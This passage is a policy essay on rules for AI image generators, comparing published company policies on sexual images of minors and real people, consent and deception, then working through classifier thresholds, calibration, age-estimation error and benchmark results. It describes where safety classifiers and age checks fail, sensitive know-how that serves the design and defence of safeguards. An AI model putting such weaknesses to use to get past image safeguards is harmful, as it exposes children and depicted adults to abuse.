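Most of these laws apply to people who publish fakes, so companies have considerable freedom to decide which non-sexual pictures their generators will make.

| Rule | Cost to satirists and historians | Cost to the people shown |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all named people | They lose nearly every real subject | Little, except that they can't get harmless pictures of themselves |
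| Refuse private people only | They lose ordinary people caught up in the news | Public figures remain exposed to deceptive or degrading pictures |
| Allow people to opt out | They lose anyone who objects, possibly including the powerful | Anyone who hasn't heard of the option remains exposed |
| Require people to opt in | They lose everyone who doesn't volunteer | Little if the checks work |

OpenAI has used several of these rules. For still images, it moved in 2025 from blocking public figures to letting them opt out. For Sora 2, it asked living people to opt in. Users could upload their own likeness, choose who else could use it and later withdraw permission. At launch, Sora 2 included copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, but three days later OpenAI switched to opt-in for those as well. Popp reports that some users could still generate such characters after the switch.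 Rothman shows audiences a Sora clip of the actress Jenna Ortega as Wednesday Addams, and is sure that Ortega never gave permission.

Stricter rules make more sense for video than for still pictures, because a talking, moving likeness is often more convincing and can replace a performer's work. They also make more sense for private people, who have not sought public attention. But a company that demanded proof of consent for every photograph would block a birthday card showing the user's brother as an astronaut. It would do better to allow harmless edits and refuse degrading ones, though it will sometimes misjudge a joke between friends.

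Letting public figures opt out of AI images of themselves also lets politicians block satire. A company could limit this problem by letting officeholders opt out of realistic images only, so that anyone could still make an obvious caricature. Satirists would lose some good material, since a parody is often funnier when it looks real. But they could still criticise the politician, and voters would be less likely to mistake the image for news.

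## Turning the distinctions into written rules

Companies keep part of their content specifications private. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that the public version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, may leave out details. Even so, the published rules show which distinctions a company has put in writing and which it has left to its software.

### What four companies publish

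OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and has separate rules for its customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all its products, and *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) adds guidance on pictures. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 has detailed rules on sexual content. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document was reorganised a year later around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the red lines, which forbid any help with creating CSAM, had not changed.

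Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is dated 17 December. The current policy for xAI's Grok, now published under the name SpaceXSI (2026), took effect on 14 August.

| Point | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined minors | Bans sexual content "whether fictional or real" | Bans content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" | Bans "sexualizing or exploiting children" |
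| Drawn minors | No exception for drawings | No specific exception for drawings | No exception for drawings |
| Imagined adults | Bars erotica, except in artistic, scientific and similar contexts (2025) | Bars sexually explicit content, with possible exceptions for art, science and education | No specific rule |
| Identifiable adults in sexual scenes | Bans "non-consensual intimate content" | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery | Bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and other sexual alterations |
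| Consent | Requires explicit consent before a user edits anyone's picture (2025) | Mentions consent without defining it | No exception for people who consent |

OpenAI has the clearest rule on imagined children. In the 2025 Model Spec, sexual content involving minors is the only material that a model must never produce, even when a user supplies it and wants it changed. The company also wants US states to cover synthetic material in their CSAM laws, according to its *Child Protection Blueprint*. Google and SpaceXSI probably mean to cover imagined children too, but their wording leaves room for argument, since nobody can exploit a child who does not exist. Runway, which makes video generators, uses a broader phrase. *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes classifiers that look for attempts to create CSAM "or other sexual content involving children". That wording avoids any debate about whether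 a picture meets the legal definition of CSAM.

Google reserves the right to make exceptions "to these policies" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, and this wording does not rule out exceptions to the ban on child abuse material. Google surely does not intend an artistic exception to that ban, and it described the whole update that added the clause as a simplification that changed neither the policies nor their enforcement. Even so, the policy should state that a ban this important has no exceptions.

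SpaceXSI's rule on real people is stricter than the others because it applies even when the person consents. An earlier xAI policy banned pornographic likenesses and privacy violations in general terms but did not explicitly mention undressing someone. In January 2026, after the scandal over Grok, xAI stopped the chatbot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", even for paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

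A company's documents sometimes set different rules on consent. OpenAI's 2025 image guidance requires users to have a friend's explicit consent to turn the friend's photograph into a watercolour. Its 2026 usage policies require consent to use someone's likeness only if the use "could confuse authenticity", which a watercolour is unlikely to do. Google's policy forbids using personal data without "legally-required consent", but Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, lists "using someone's image without their consent" as misuse, whether or not the law requires consent. Neither company explains in these documents how it would check whether the person agreed.

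A specification that fills these gaps needs to rank its rules, because one request can fall under several. One workable order is children, identifiable adults, harmful deceptions and then erotica, with everything else allowed. Earlier rules override later ones, so the rule permitting erotica never permits sexual images of children.

### No sexual images of children

The generator should never make a sexual image of anyone under eighteen, or newly depict a minor naked, real or imagined, whether the picture looks like a photograph or a cartoon. Hardly anyone disputes this for real children. For imagined ones, the legal risk and the possible harm to real children outweigh what users lose. The case is weakest for drawings, where there is less evidence of harm. But realism is a matter of degree, so an exception for drawings would require software to decide whether each picture counts as one, in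 the category where mistakes are most serious.

Comic artists and novelists can fairly object that the rule blocks some serious work. The 2025 Model Spec limits this loss by distinguishing a subject from its sexual depiction. The model may discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way, for instance in sex education or when someone recounts their own experience. When it refuses a sexual story, it can offer one about the psychological and legal consequences instead. An image generator can likewise illustrate a story about abuse with a non-sexual picture.

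A rule that also covers simple nakedness goes further than the companies' published wording. A picture of a naked child is not necessarily sexual, as family albums show, but an innocent picture can be misused elsewhere, and the software cannot identify who is requesting it. Parents can take such pictures themselves, so they lose little if a generator refuses.

### Apparent age and stated age

A rule about people under eighteen is easy to write but hard to apply to an imagined person, who has only an apparent age and perhaps a stated one.

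If a company went by stated age alone, software could check the rule by reading the prompt, but users could pass off a figure who looks like a child as an adult by giving her age as three hundred.

A rule based on apparent age alone avoids that problem but misses prompts that explicitly describe a minor. If a prompt describes a fifteen-year-old and the model draws someone who looks twenty-five, the user still requested a picture of a fifteen-year-old, and other viewers will see a caption that gives that age. Apparent age is also an estimate, so it makes no sense to ignore explicit wording that contradicts it.

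Under the safer rule, the generator refuses anything sexual or nude if either the words or the picture indicate a minor. Stated age should include anything the user wrote about age earlier in the conversation, as well as indirect statements. One example in the 2025 Model Spec depends on a character's year at school, with no numerical age given. If the words give no age and the picture leaves real doubt, the generator should also refuse sexual or nude content.

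Real people also have a true age, and the rule should apply the lowest of the three ages. A real child is still a child even if the software makes her look thirty. A forty-year-old woman's consent does not make it acceptable to create a sexual picture from a photograph of her at twelve, because the picture would still show a twelve-year-old.

The main objection to the age test comes from adults who look young, including some small women and some people with medical conditions that affect growth. Each refusal implies that a picture of a body like theirs is indecent, and the same people are affected every time. That is a reason to apply the test only to sexual and nude images, since in an ordinary portrait it does not matter whether someone is seventeen or twenty-three. The test also adds few refusals for real adults, because a general-purpose generator should refuse to make sexual images of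 them anyway.

Drawing styles that give every character large eyes and a small chin are harder to write rules for, because looking young is weaker evidence of a character's age. The best guide is probably Canada's reasonable-observer test, applied to the whole body and the setting. If the answer is still unclear, the generator should refuse here too. It will then refuse many sexual drawings of characters whom fans regard as adults, and those fans could fairly complain that the rule comes close to banning a style.

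### No sexual images of identifiable people

A general-purpose generator should refuse to make a sexual or nude image of an identifiable adult, drawn or realistic, whatever the user says about consent. It should also refuse to remove clothing from someone in an uploaded photograph, even if the result leaves them in underwear or a swimsuit. The EU's ban doesn't cover underwear or swimsuit results, but the xAI restriction of January 2026 did. Clothing shops that offer virtual try-ons could object to this rule, as they could to Minnesota's law.

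A person can become identifiable through a name, a photograph or a resemblance, and each needs its own test.

**Names.** A famous name identifies a real person, and so does a description that fits only one person, such as the current holder of an office. An ordinary name is less clear, because a novelist may invent an Anna Kowalska although real women have that name. The name should count as identifying if the user links it to a real person's life, for instance by mentioning a workplace or a town. A request can also identify someone without a name, as "my neighbour" does, even if the software can never determine who that is.

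**Photographs.** The simplest rule treats anyone in an uploaded photograph as identifiable, so the company doesn't need to work out who the person is or whether the face is visible. This follows Benn's view that a picture made from a woman's photograph is still a picture of her after the user has cropped out her face. The rule will also cover some imagined people, because users upload faces that a generator invented. An invisible watermark such as SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI puts into pictures from Images 2.5, doesn't solve this. It shows only that software made the picture, and the person in it may still be real.

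**Resemblance.** To rule out all chance resemblances, a company would have to compare each new face with a database of everyone's, which would invade far more people's privacy than it protected. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. A company should therefore ignore a chance resemblance until a user adds a real person's name, or the person recognises herself and complains. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* describes a form that the person shown, or someone authorised to act for her, can fill in without an account. Celebrities are a partial exception, because a resemblance to one may come from the training data rather than chance. A company could check sexual images against a limited list of celebrities, but it would have to store measurements of their faces.

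### Consent that nobody can see

A company cannot tell from a picture whether the woman shown agreed to it, so it has to verify her consent, take the user's word for it, or refuse the whole class of images.

Taking the user's word works well when a lie would do little damage. OpenAI's image guidance effectively does this for edits in general, which is fine for a birthday card. Taking the user's word fails for sexual images because the people the rule is meant to stop are the most willing to lie. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the model should decline to write political persuasion tailored to a particular person even if the user claims to be that person, since anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the target.

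To verify consent, the company would have to compare the face in the photograph with a live camera image of the person, check proof of age, show the person the exact request and record their agreement to it. It would have to do this for everyone in the photograph and give them a way to withdraw, as Sora 2 did for people who lent it their likeness.

Even then, the company would know who agreed but not why, and a controlling partner may have pressured them. The company would also hold identity documents linked to nude pictures, which blackmailers would want to steal. A specialised service might manage these risks, but a general-purpose product that people mostly use for slides and greeting cards is poorly suited to doing so.

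The remaining option is to refuse the whole class of requests. This takes a real choice away from adults, and the objection is strongest for people with an ordinary reason to ask, such as a woman who wants to imagine her body after breast reconstruction, or an artist working from her own photograph. They would need the specialised service or a surgeon's software, and where Minnesota's law applies, they would not have even that. For a general-purpose generator, the loss is still worth accepting, because wrongly allowing a request can give a stranger a nude image of the woman, which is worse than wrongly denying her a picture.

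### Deception, erotica and everything else

For non-sexual pictures of real people, consent is no longer the main test. The generator should refuse a realistic picture of an identifiable person, such as a forged photograph of a bribe, if viewers would probably believe it and that belief could do serious harm. It should also refuse pictures that degrade private people.

Satirists can fairly object that a company has no special skill in judging which beliefs are harmful. The generator can restrict them less by offering an obvious caricature instead of refusing outright. Companies do not yet fully separate satire from abuse. In its tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a catch-all category with religious satire, so a single result covers both.

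A generator should make erotica of imagined adults only when an operator, meaning a business that builds its own product on the generator, has chosen to offer it to verified adults. This rule needs a definition of erotica that excludes ordinary nudes. Google's policy has a reasonable one in its example of content made "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". A life-drawing study of an imagined adult is not erotica by that test, so the generator can make it by default.

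Misjudging an invented person's age rarely matters unless a service makes erotica. Every erotic picture depends on that judgment, so the service will sometimes produce sexual images of figures who look under eighteen. This is a practical reason to leave erotica off by default, though some adults will find even that paternalistic, since no real person appears in the picture. An operator that turns erotica on should require figures who clearly look adult, which is stricter than requiring that they not look like children.

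Everything else should be allowed, including ordinary pictures of children, and the specification should say so explicitly. If it lists only prohibitions, people who train and tune classifiers have no written reason to allow a doubtful picture. The 2025 Model Spec also tells models to assume good intentions when a request is unclear, and never to ask users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse.

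A question on Google's developer forum shows the problem with leaving permissions unwritten. In *Content policy clarification*, Julie described a plan to turn photographs of real children into non-realistic illustrations for a printed product, with their parents' consent. She asked whether Google's policy allowed this and whether she could get written confirmation before building a business on it. She was told that Google does not approve individual uses. A company with millions of customers can hardly vet each one, but a published sentence permitting non-sexual illustrations of children would have answered her question and others like it.

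Under a broad permission, some people will misuse innocent pictures, as groomers do when they put a portrait of an invented teenager on a fake account. A company can respond better by watching for suspicious account activity than by banning all such portraits. A ban would block schoolbook illustrators and novelists, and a groomer could use a stolen photograph instead.

### Who may change which rule

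OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation or a product. Only OpenAI can vary a "system" rule, for example according to a user's age. Rules that developers can change rank below these, followed by rules that users can change. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially intact in the 2026 version. In the 2025 version, the ban on sexual content involving minors was a root rule and the restriction on erotica was a system rule, so developers could not switch erotica on themselves. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to let developers and users enable it in age-appropriate settings, while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes.

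The same idea can sort the rules for an image generator.

| Rule | The company | An operator | A verified adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sexual or nude images of minors | Cannot change it | Cannot change it | Cannot change it |
| No sexual images of identifiable people | Can approve a separate service that verifies consent, where the law allows | Cannot change it | Cannot change it |
| No harmful deceptions | Can make exceptions, such as a film scene that the actor has approved | Cannot change it | Cannot change it |
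| No erotica showing imagined adults | Can change it | Can change it for verified adults | Can turn it on if the operator offers it |
| Ordinary pictures allowed | Can restrict them | Can restrict them | Can restrict what they see |

Operators control erotica settings because they know their audience better than the company does. A homework app and a publisher of adult comics need different settings. One objection is that operators make money by being lax. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law, but that does little for a victim if the developer disappears. The company should therefore keep running its own checks on what operators' products generate, and be able to cut operators off.

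Verifying that a user is an adult changes only what that user may see. It doesn't establish how old the person in the picture is or whether she agreed. OpenAI says it applies content protections to users who give an age under eighteen when they sign up. Believing these users is sensible, since few adults would lie to get a more restricted product. A claim to be over eighteen needs evidence, because many teenagers would lie to avoid the restrictions.

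An absolute rule must also apply to the company's own process for granting exceptions. OpenAI's 2026 usage policies allow case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" for approved partners, with national security work as the example, but they don't list which restrictions are eligible. A specification should list the restrictions that are never eligible. Researchers who test safeguards against CSAM may need a separate legal arrangement, which a customer contract cannot provide.

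### Six borderline requests

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. A request is a better test when the rules conflict, or when a small change to the request would reverse the answer.

If a nurse asks for a labelled diagram showing how to examine a breast for lumps, the generator should draw it, because the body is anonymous and adult and the purpose is medical. If the nurse uploads a photograph of a patient and asks the software to show her undressed, the generator should refuse, even if the patient agreed, because a general-purpose product cannot check her consent. A hospital system with its own consent records could do it with the company's approval. The generator should also refuse to draw a diagram of a child's naked body. Some doctors and teachers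 would have a proper use for one, but they can find such diagrams in medical textbooks.

A student uploads Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and asks for brighter colours and more sea on the left, for a poster. The generator can do this even though Venus is naked, because the student already has the picture and the edit adds no nudity. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets models translate or reformat sensitive material that a user provides for similar reasons. If the student asks for Venus as a photograph, the generator has to make a new nude of an imagined adult, which is acceptable as a figure study but not as erotica. If a painting includes naked cherubs, the generator can correct the colours of the whole canvas but should not redraw the cherubs. If it can't correct the colours without redrawing them, it should decline.

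Suppose a user asks for a portrait of an imagined 22-year-old lawyer in a suit, and the face comes out looking about sixteen. The generator should deliver the picture, because the age test applies only to sexual and nude images. If the user then asks for the same lawyer in lingerie, the generator should refuse, since the test uses the lower of the stated and apparent ages. It shouldn't offer to make the face look older and continue, because the user has already chosen that face for the picture. It can offer another portrait in ordinary clothes.

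When a man uploads a photograph, says it shows him, and asks to see how he would look with a beard, the company can take his word for it because a lie would do little harm. If he asks to see himself naked, the generator should refuse, because the same lie would produce an intimate image of another man. It should also decline to take off his shirt, though it can change the background of a holiday photograph in which he is already wearing swimming trunks. An honest user will find this silly, but the rule has to apply to everyone because the software can't tell whether a user is lying.

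A cartoonist asks an image generator for a caricature of her president as a peacock, admiring himself in a mirror while the palace burns behind him. This doesn't require the president's permission, and the generator should draw it however unflattering it is. A lifelike photograph of him setting the fire would be different, since some viewers might believe it. A sexual caricature is the hardest case. Cartoonists have drawn rulers in obscene situations for centuries, and the EU's ban would not cover an image that is obviously a drawing. The generator should still refuse, because an exception for politicians would need a list of who counts as one, and women in politics already receive most of this abuse. Refusing limits satire, since cartoonists who want such pictures will have to draw them themselves.

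Finally, a survivor of childhood abuse asks for a painting for an exhibition about what happened to her. She wants a child's bedroom at night, with an empty bed and a man's shadow across the door. Her prompt contains words that often appear in prohibited requests, but the generator should make the painting because the rule concerns what the picture shows, and this one shows an empty room.

She then uploads a photograph of herself at eight and asks the software to put that child in the room, fully clothed. This is the hardest of the six to decide. If she is telling the truth, the face and history are her own, but if the user is someone else, the company has made a picture that presents a real child as a victim of abuse. The generator should refuse and offer an invented child seen from behind instead. She may feel disbelieved, so the company should explain in the refusal that it cannot check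 who is in a photograph and give her a way to reach a person who can reconsider.

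## Setting the classifier's threshold

Setting a classifier's threshold means trading false refusals against missed violations. A company that can say how much worse one mistake is than the other can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### The formula

Suppose a picture has a probability p of breaking a rule. Call the cost of a missed violation C_m and the cost of a false refusal C_r. If the system delivers the picture, the expected cost is p × C_m. If it refuses, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has blocked something permitted, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_r. Refusing is better when p × C_m is larger than (1 − p) × C_r, which rearranges to:

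p > C_r / (C_r + C_m)

The threshold depends only on how much worse a missed violation is than a false refusal, so neither needs a dollar value. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the system should refuse a picture that is 99.8 per cent likely to be innocent. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2.

Every threshold implies a ratio between how bad it is to wrongly refuse a request and how bad it is to wrongly allow one, even if nobody chose that ratio. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

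The distinctions between real and imagined people, adults and minors, and photographs and drawings affect how much weight the formula gives each kind of error. The illustrative ratios below show how each cell of the grid can have its own threshold.

| Possible violation | Missed violation compared with false refusal | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a minor | 1,000 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Sexual image of an identifiable adult | 200 to 1 | 0.005 |
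| Realistic deception about a politician | 4 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Erotica of an imagined adult, where the operator has not enabled it | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Political caricature that might mislead a few viewers | 1 to 3 | 0.75 |

In the last row a false refusal is the worse mistake, because it suppresses satire to prevent a small harm. Someone who thinks an image of a real child is ten times as bad as one of an imagined child could use a threshold of 0.0001 for the real child. But software often can't distinguish the two, so in practice the stricter threshold would have to cover both.

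The threshold also depends on the action it triggers. At 0.001, an innocent user who is refused loses one picture. Closing the user's account or reporting them to the police at the same score would mean accusing up to 999 innocent people for each guilty one, so those actions need much stronger evidence. Amazon, for example, had to retract reports after passing on whatever an automated scan flagged.

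### Should every violation have a price?

Many people will object to the first row of the table, because a ratio of 1,000 to 1 implies that one more sexual image of a child is acceptable if it spares 1,001 customers a refusal. They will argue that sparing customers inconvenience is the wrong kind of reason to allow such an image.

Even a company that accepts the objection can't set the threshold at zero, because almost any picture of a person has some tiny probability of breaking the rule, and the generator would have to refuse almost all of them. Any company that runs a generator accepts some risk. But failing to stop an image is different from deciding that the image was worth allowing. A company can respect that difference by first fixing the highest rate of missed violations it will tolerate, and only then reducing false refusals as far as that limit allows. An economist could still calculate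 from the result how many false refusals the company accepts to prevent one more missed violation. Under this approach, though, the company can't loosen the limit in response to customer complaints. The EU's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned images resembles a limit of this kind.

A company that counts only its own losses will probably set C_m too low, because false refusals annoy its customers while missed violations mostly hurt people who have never used the product. A fine can correct this or overcorrect it. Under Minnesota's law, a single failure can cost $500,000. If a false refusal costs the company ten cents in lost business, the ratio is 5 million to 1 and the threshold is 0.0000002. A generator with that threshold would refuse nearly every picture of someone at a beach.

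### What a score means

The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If a classifier is *calibrated*, about a fifth of the pictures it scores at 0.2 break the rule. Developers can check this by having people label a sample of pictures from each range of scores.

A classifier that is calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in use. Suppose half the pictures in the test set are violations. A score of 0.9 then means that a picture is nine times as likely to be a violation as not. On a live service where only one request in 1,000 is a violation, the odds of a violation before the classifier scores the picture are 1 to 999. The same evidence multiplies those odds by nine, which gives a probability of about 0.9 per cent, not 90 per cent. The system should deliver that picture if the threshold is 0.2 and refuse it if the threshold is 0.001.

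Low thresholds are particularly hard to check. If 10,000 pictures each have a true probability of 0.001 of violating the policy, reviewers should find about ten violations, but they could easily find five or fifteen by chance.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are violations. The table compares two settings. Recall is the share of violations that the system catches.

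| Setting | Violations caught | Permitted requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% recall, 1% false positives | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% recall, 5% false positives | 999 | 49,950 | 2% |

Even at the looser setting, the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on both permitted requests and violations. Ten out of eleven refusals are still mistakes, because permitted requests vastly outnumber violations. At OpenAI's volume of more than 3 billion images a week, wrongly refusing 1 per cent would mean about 30 million mistaken refusals a week. Companies should therefore word refusals for a reader who has probably done nothing wrong.

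The stricter setting catches nine more violations and refuses 39,960 more permitted requests, or 4,440 for each extra violation caught. It is worth using only if a missed violation is more than 4,440 times as bad as a false refusal. If the company considers a missed violation 1,000 times as bad, it should keep the looser setting.

When violations are rarer, the classifier refuses more permitted requests for each violation it catches. If only ten requests in the million were violations, the looser setting would catch nearly all ten but still refuse about 10,000 permitted requests, roughly 1,000 for each violation caught.

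A slower, more careful check on whatever the first classifier flags can remove many of these false refusals. Suppose that in the original example it confirms 99 per cent of the violations and clears 95 per cent of the permitted requests. False refusals fall from 9,990 to about 500, and about ten more violations get through. If a missed violation is 4 times as bad as a false refusal, the second check is well worth adding. If it is 1,000 times as bad, adding the check is slightly worse than refusing everything the first classifier flagged, so the most serious category would need a more accurate second check.

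### Combining several scores

The rule against sexual images of minors depends on two judgments, whether the picture is sexual and whether it shows a minor. Giving each judgment its own threshold, and refusing only when a picture exceeds both, lets through pictures that are far too likely to break the rule. For example, if both thresholds are 0.5, a picture that scores 0.49 for "sexual" and 0.9 for "minor" gets through. If the scores are calibrated and independent, the probability that it breaks the rule is 0.49 × 0.9, or 44 per cent, hundreds of times the threshold of 0.001.

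Misses also add up when each classifier has its own threshold. If one classifier catches 95 per cent of sexual pictures and another catches 95 per cent of minors, together they catch only about 90 per cent of pictures that are both. If the rule also required a third, equally accurate classifier to score the person as identifiable, it would catch about 86 per cent. This is a good reason to treat anyone in an uploaded photograph as identifiable, because doing so requires no estimate and so adds no errors.

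Multiplying the probabilities is better, but it assumes that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated. A dark or blurred picture may confuse both. A developer could avoid the assumption by training one classifier on the combined question, but for this category that would require illegal images.

One picture can also come close to breaking several rules. Suppose a picture has a 0.0006 probability of being a sexual image of a minor and a separate 0.003 probability of being a sexual image of an identifiable adult. Both probabilities are below the thresholds in the earlier table. But if a false refusal has a loss of 1, the expected loss from delivering the picture is 0.0006 × 1,000 plus 0.003 × 200, or 1.2, so the system should refuse it. A company will miss cases like this if it checks each rule separately instead of comparing total expected losses.

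When any one of several checks can block a picture, fewer violations get through, but more permitted pictures are refused. If five checks each wrongly block 1 per cent of permitted pictures and their errors are unrelated, together they will block nearly 5 per cent. Additional checks usually catch fewer violations than their individual miss rates suggest, because different checks tend to miss the same pictures. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, 27 violations got past both the prompt check and the image check. If the two checks' misses had been unrelated, only about 20 would have.

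Breaking a difficult judgment into smaller ones can still help if the software looks at the evidence for each. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and posters giving dangerous medical advice. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6 per cent of 500 harmful images when asked for a single judgment under a general safety policy. It caught 90.8 per cent when asked to check separately for the relevant content, the potential for real harm and the way the image supported that harm, with an exception for harmless contexts. With these separate checks, it wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless images, but with so small a sample the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 refusals per million harmless images.

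Zhu and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 14.6 per cent of the harmful images when given only the picture and 43 per cent when also given the prompt. This supports judging words and pictures together. Detecting nudity is a different problem from detecting forged paperwork, so the gain may not be the same size.

### The age buffer

A service that makes erotica of imagined adults relies on software to estimate how old each figure looks. Because the estimates are imprecise, the cut-off has to be well above eighteen.

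Suppose the estimates are right on average and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. To let through only 1 per cent of 17-year-olds, the cut-off must be 2.33 standard deviations above 17, which is 17 + 2.33 × 3, or about 24. A 21-year-old then passes only if the software overestimates her age by at least 3 years, or one standard deviation. The system therefore refuses about 84 per cent of 21-year-olds, half of all 24-year-olds and 16 per cent of 27-year-olds.

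If more accurate software reduced the standard deviation to 1.5 years, the cut-off could fall to about 20.5, and the system would refuse only 37 per cent of 21-year-olds.

The best independent figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of age-estimation software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. In the August 2025 update of 33 algorithms, the lowest average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 to 2.6 years, depending on the type of photograph. If the errors follow a normal curve, a standard deviation of 3 years corresponds to an average error of 2.4 years, so the accuracy assumed in the example above is close to that of the best software of 2025.

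In practice, though, large overestimates are much more common than a normal curve predicts. The table uses Regula's algorithm, which had the smallest average error on photographs from immigration offices.

| Cut-off | 17-year-olds let through: normal curve | 17-year-olds let through: measured | 20-year-olds refused: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 88% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 97% |

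Even this algorithm would need a cut-off between 25 and 28 to let through only 1 per cent of 17-year-olds. The worst algorithm let through 52 per cent of them at a cut-off of 25.

Average error is also a poor way to choose between products. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that it does not show how often the software makes large overestimates, the errors that let minors through. In February 2026, for example, one algorithm was among the ten best on average error for most groups but ranked 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest false-positive rate at a cut-off of 25 was 1.7 per cent, with a margin of one percentage point. That is not clearly better than the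 leading results from 2025, although the gaps between demographic groups were narrowing.

Those gaps can be large. At a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's algorithm let through about 8 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but only 0.6 per cent of boys born there and 0.6 per cent of girls born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms let through more girls than boys, though a few let through more boys. Software that tends to overestimate a group's ages gives minors in that group less protection, while software that tends to underestimate them causes more false refusals for the group's adults.

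For sexual images, one cut-off strict enough for the worst-protected group is a better choice than a different cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs would require the company to sort people by sex and ancestry, which would introduce more errors. The single strict cut-off will cause more false refusals for adults in the other groups.

The buffer is harder to apply to an image generator than to a bar in some ways and easier in others. An imagined person who looks too young can't show identification as a bar's customer can. Imagined people also have no true age, so a developer can check the estimates only against the judgments of human viewers. NIST's photographs show real people, mostly facing the camera, whereas generated figures may be turned away, dramatically lit or drawn. But unlike a bar, which can't choose its customers, a service can instruct its model to draw people who are plainly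 in their thirties, so few pictures will be close to the cut-off.

### What the published figures leave out

In OpenAI's tests of the main version of Images 2.5, 1.09 per cent of prompts written to provoke violations across all categories led to a prohibited picture that a user would have seen, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. For sexual content, the rate was 0.52 per cent, compared with 2.07 per cent for Images 2.0.

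The percentages differ fourfold, but they are what a test of 193 sexual prompts would produce if one bad picture got through with the new model and four with the old. With so few cases, the true rate for the new model could be nearly 3 per cent. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in pictures shown was statistically significant.

The more important gap is that the results omit the rate of false refusals. Any company can reduce missed violations by lowering the threshold, so the miss rate alone doesn't show whether the classifier has improved or the system has just become stricter. To show which happened, a company would need to publish both rates at the same threshold, with false refusals measured on ordinary requests.

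Researchers often combine the two kinds of mistake in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and balances recall against the share of refusals that are correct. F1 is useful for comparing classifiers on the same images, but it depends on what share of them are violations. The classifier with 99 per cent recall and 1 per cent false positives would score 99 on a test set that was half violations, but about 17 on the service where one request in 1,000 is a violation.

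### Whether a classifier follows a changed rule

Companies change their rules, and an operator's rules may differ from the company's. Rewriting the specification achieves little if the classifier keeps enforcing the old version.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 62 pairs of images. Each pair contained a harmful picture and a copy in which an image editor had changed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five written policies, from one that allowed everything to one that banned even a kiss. The classifier received an image and a policy and had to predict whether the policy allowed the image.

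Llama Guard scored 100 under the policy that allowed everything, 42 under one of the conventional policies and 0 under the other three, which suggests that it called nearly every image safe regardless of the policy. Training on one policy made the results worse. After conventional training on the most permissive policy, a general model from the Qwen family scored 100 on that policy and 0 on all the others.

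The policy most relevant to an operator that has enabled erotica allowed sexually suggestive images but still banned content such as extreme violence. No classifier had an F1 score above about 23 on it. This may be partly because F1 tends to fall when few images are prohibited, but the models also tended to apply their usual standard of what is unsafe instead of the policy's.

Piao and colleagues proposed a training method that rewards a model for applying whichever policy it receives. On their own test, this raised the average score only from 48.7 to 49.4, and a version trained on more ordinary data scored lower than the untrained model. The models were fairly small, and larger ones that reason before answering may do better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which was not in the test, is one such model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer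 AI*, developers give it a written policy for classifying messages and can change the policy without retraining the model.

A classifier given a new policy may still apply it incorrectly. After any rule change, a company should measure the classifier's errors again and recalibrate its scores, because a threshold chosen for the old rule may not suit the new one.

### The category that is hardest to test

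A company can test most rules by writing hostile prompts and counting how many of the resulting images break the rule. For sexual images of minors, that test could itself be a crime, and good intentions may not help, as the damages against Dean Boland showed.

This matters most where the threshold is lowest. To be 95 per cent confident that its checks miss fewer than one violation in 1,000, a company would need to test them on about 3,000 violations without a miss, and few companies could lawfully collect that many.

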